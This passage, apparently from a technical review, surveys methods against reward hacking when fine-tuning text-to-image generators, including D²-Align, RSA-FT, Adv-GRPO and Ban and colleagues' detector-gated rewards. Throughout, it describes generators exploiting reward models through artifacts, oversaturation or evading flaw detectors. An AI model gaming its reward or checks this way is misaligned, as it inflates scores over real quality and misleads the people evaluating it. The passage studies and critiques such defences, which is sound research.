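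SRPO also depends on how well the reward model has learned the added phrase. It worked best with "painting", the most common style word in HPSv2's training data. With "Cyberpunk", which is rarer, it produced grid-like artifacts and hardly improved on the original.

### Learning the correction

Chen and colleagues replace SRPO's hand-picked phrases with a learned one. Their method, D²-Align, adds a vector $b$ to the prompt's embedding $e$ inside the reward model. Leaving out a rescaling step, the corrected embedding is

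$$\tilde{e} = (e - b) + \omega\big[(e + b) - (e - b)\big] = e + (2\omega - 1)\,b$$

With their setting of $\omega = 1.5$, this equals $e + 2b$. The program first freezes the generator and finds the $b$ that gives its images the highest corrected reward. It then freezes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected reward.

Chen and colleagues say that this removes the reward model's biases, but the search for $b$ uses no new human judgments that could identify a bias. The correction may work partly because $b$ moves the target toward images the original generator already makes, which would act as a restraint, like a KL penalty.

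D²-Align worked well in its developers' tests. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.343, a smaller gain than with Flow-GRPO, but PickScore and ImageReward rose too. Images were more diverse than the original generator's on all four measures, with style coverage rising from 0.179 to 0.253. People in the user study preferred D²-Align most often. GenEval still fell from 0.663 to 0.636, so the correction didn't prevent all the damage. Most of the diversity evidence comes from DivGenBench, which the same team designed.

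### Rewards that survive small changes

A high score that disappears after a tiny change to the image probably doesn't reflect quality. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, therefore train on the lowest reward near an image instead of the reward of the image itself:

$$\tilde{r}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

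The approximation moves the image one small step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. If one image scores 0.36 but drops to 0.27 after this step, and another scores 0.32 and drops to 0.31, training favors the second. RSA-FT also makes a small change to the generator's weights that lowers the reward, then computes the training update at the changed weights. Like the adversarially trained classifier of Kawar and colleagues, it is meant to provide more meaningful gradients, but it doesn't require retraining the reward model. It does require extra gradient computation at every training step.

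Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured how far the reward dropped after such a step. Larger drops went with lower PickScores for the images, with a correlation of −0.80. But the measurements came from successive points in training, so both could have changed with training time without one causing the other.

In training, AlignProp with HPSv2 as the reward lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21 on HPSv2's test prompts. With RSA-FT, PickScore rose to 21.53, and the HPSv2 score rose from 24.93 to 32.02, so RSA-FT helped AlignProp optimize its target as well as avoid hacking it. The benefit was very small on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3, where PickScore was 22.37 with ordinary ReFL and 22.41 with RSA-FT.

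In a study with 17 people, RSA-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning in 57 to 65 percent of comparisons on visual quality and 57 to 68 percent on matching the prompt. The study did not compare it with the original generators. Kim and Sim caution that the study was too small to be conclusive.

Averaging or minimizing the score over small changes to the image works against faint patterns but protects less against visible ones. An oversaturated sunset stays oversaturated after a tiny change, so its inflated score would probably stay high.

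### Updating the reward during training

A fixed reward model never learns from the images that exploit it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, retrain it on those images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with PickScore and a set of reference images, eight for each prompt, made by another generator, Qwen-Image. Training works as follows:

1. The generator makes 16 images for each prompt, and GRPO trains it on their PickScores.
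2. The program compares the average score of these images with that of the reference images.
3. If the generated images score higher, the program treats this as a sign of possible hacking. It retrains PickScore to give the reference images high scores and the generated ones low scores.
4. GRPO continues with the updated PickScore.

The retraining uses a GAN discriminator's loss, with the reference images in place of real ones. AdvFD applies a similar idea to Fréchet distances.

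In human comparisons, Adv-GRPO won 70 percent of the time against ordinary Flow-GRPO with the same PickScore reward. The paper describes this as a result for image quality in one place and for aesthetics in another. Another version of Adv-GRPO replaces PickScore with a small classifier on DINOv2 features. People preferred its images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 3 in 72 percent of comparisons on aesthetics.

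The method needs reference images and extra training of the reward model. Mao and colleagues ran it on eight H100 GPUs and updated only the last two layers of PickScore's image network. Because the reference images come from Qwen-Image, the updated reward gives higher scores to images that resemble that generator's output, including its quirks and defects. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating a stronger generator rather than from a better model of human preference.

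Training two networks against each other can be unstable, as in GANs. Adv-GRPO reduces the risk by updating PickScore only when the generated images score higher than the reference images, with a learning rate 60 times smaller than the generator's. The PickScore runs lasted 1,000 iterations, so good results there don't guarantee stability in much longer training. This update rule also misses hacking that happens while the generated images still score lower.

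### Does every new scorer become a new target?

The generator can learn to exploit the new reward too. A generator trained with ArtifactReward, for instance, is rewarded when Qwen2.5-VL detects no flaws, even if some are present. Since the prompt to Qwen2.5-VL makes an exception for deliberate styles, a painterly blur over a malformed hand might raise the score. Hong and colleagues' other tests give no sign that such exploitation was the main effect. On EvalAlign's test of faithfulness, the smaller generator's score rose from 0.757 with HPSv2 alone to 0.930 with ArtifactReward added. But longer or stronger optimization could expose more loopholes.

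Larger preference models also have this problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from users of Arena, a website where people compare AI-generated images. They varied brightness, contrast and saturation during training so that the model would rely less on them. When they then trained FLUX.2-dev with this model as the only reward, the images' scores kept rising while their quality leveled off and then declined.

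Their full reward adds two checklists, which a vision-language model applies to each image. One checks whether the image contains what the prompt asks for, and the other checks for unwanted additions when the prompt calls for a literal result. They also built detectors for hacks seen in training, such as garbled text that nobody requested. Some failures, such as excessive photorealism, are hard to judge from one image, so the detector compares the new image with the original generator's image for the same prompt.

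Ban and colleagues designed these detectors so that they wouldn't become new targets. A detector can cancel a positive preference reward but never add one. If $z$ is an image's normalized preference score, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise, the corrected score is

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

An image with $z = 1.5$ drops to 0 if it contains garbled text, while one with $z = -0.5$ stays at −0.5. A plain image gains nothing just by passing the check.

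This removes the incentive to satisfy the detector for its own sake, but the generator can still gain by evading it. If the generator finds a kind of garbled text that the detector misses, the image keeps its full 1.5 points. The generator is also still trained to score higher on the two checklists, and the detectors cover only hacks that someone has already noticed.

The complete recipe still produced images that people liked better. In blind comparisons on Arena, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points, equivalent to winning about 60 percent of comparisons with the original. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, or about 53 percent, with a margin of error of 13 points on the new score. Real users cast these votes, so a generator can't raise its score just by fooling the reward model. But the company behind Arena helped develop the method, and the preference model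 learned from votes on the same site. The result is better evidence that the recipe suits those voters than that it would suit people elsewhere.
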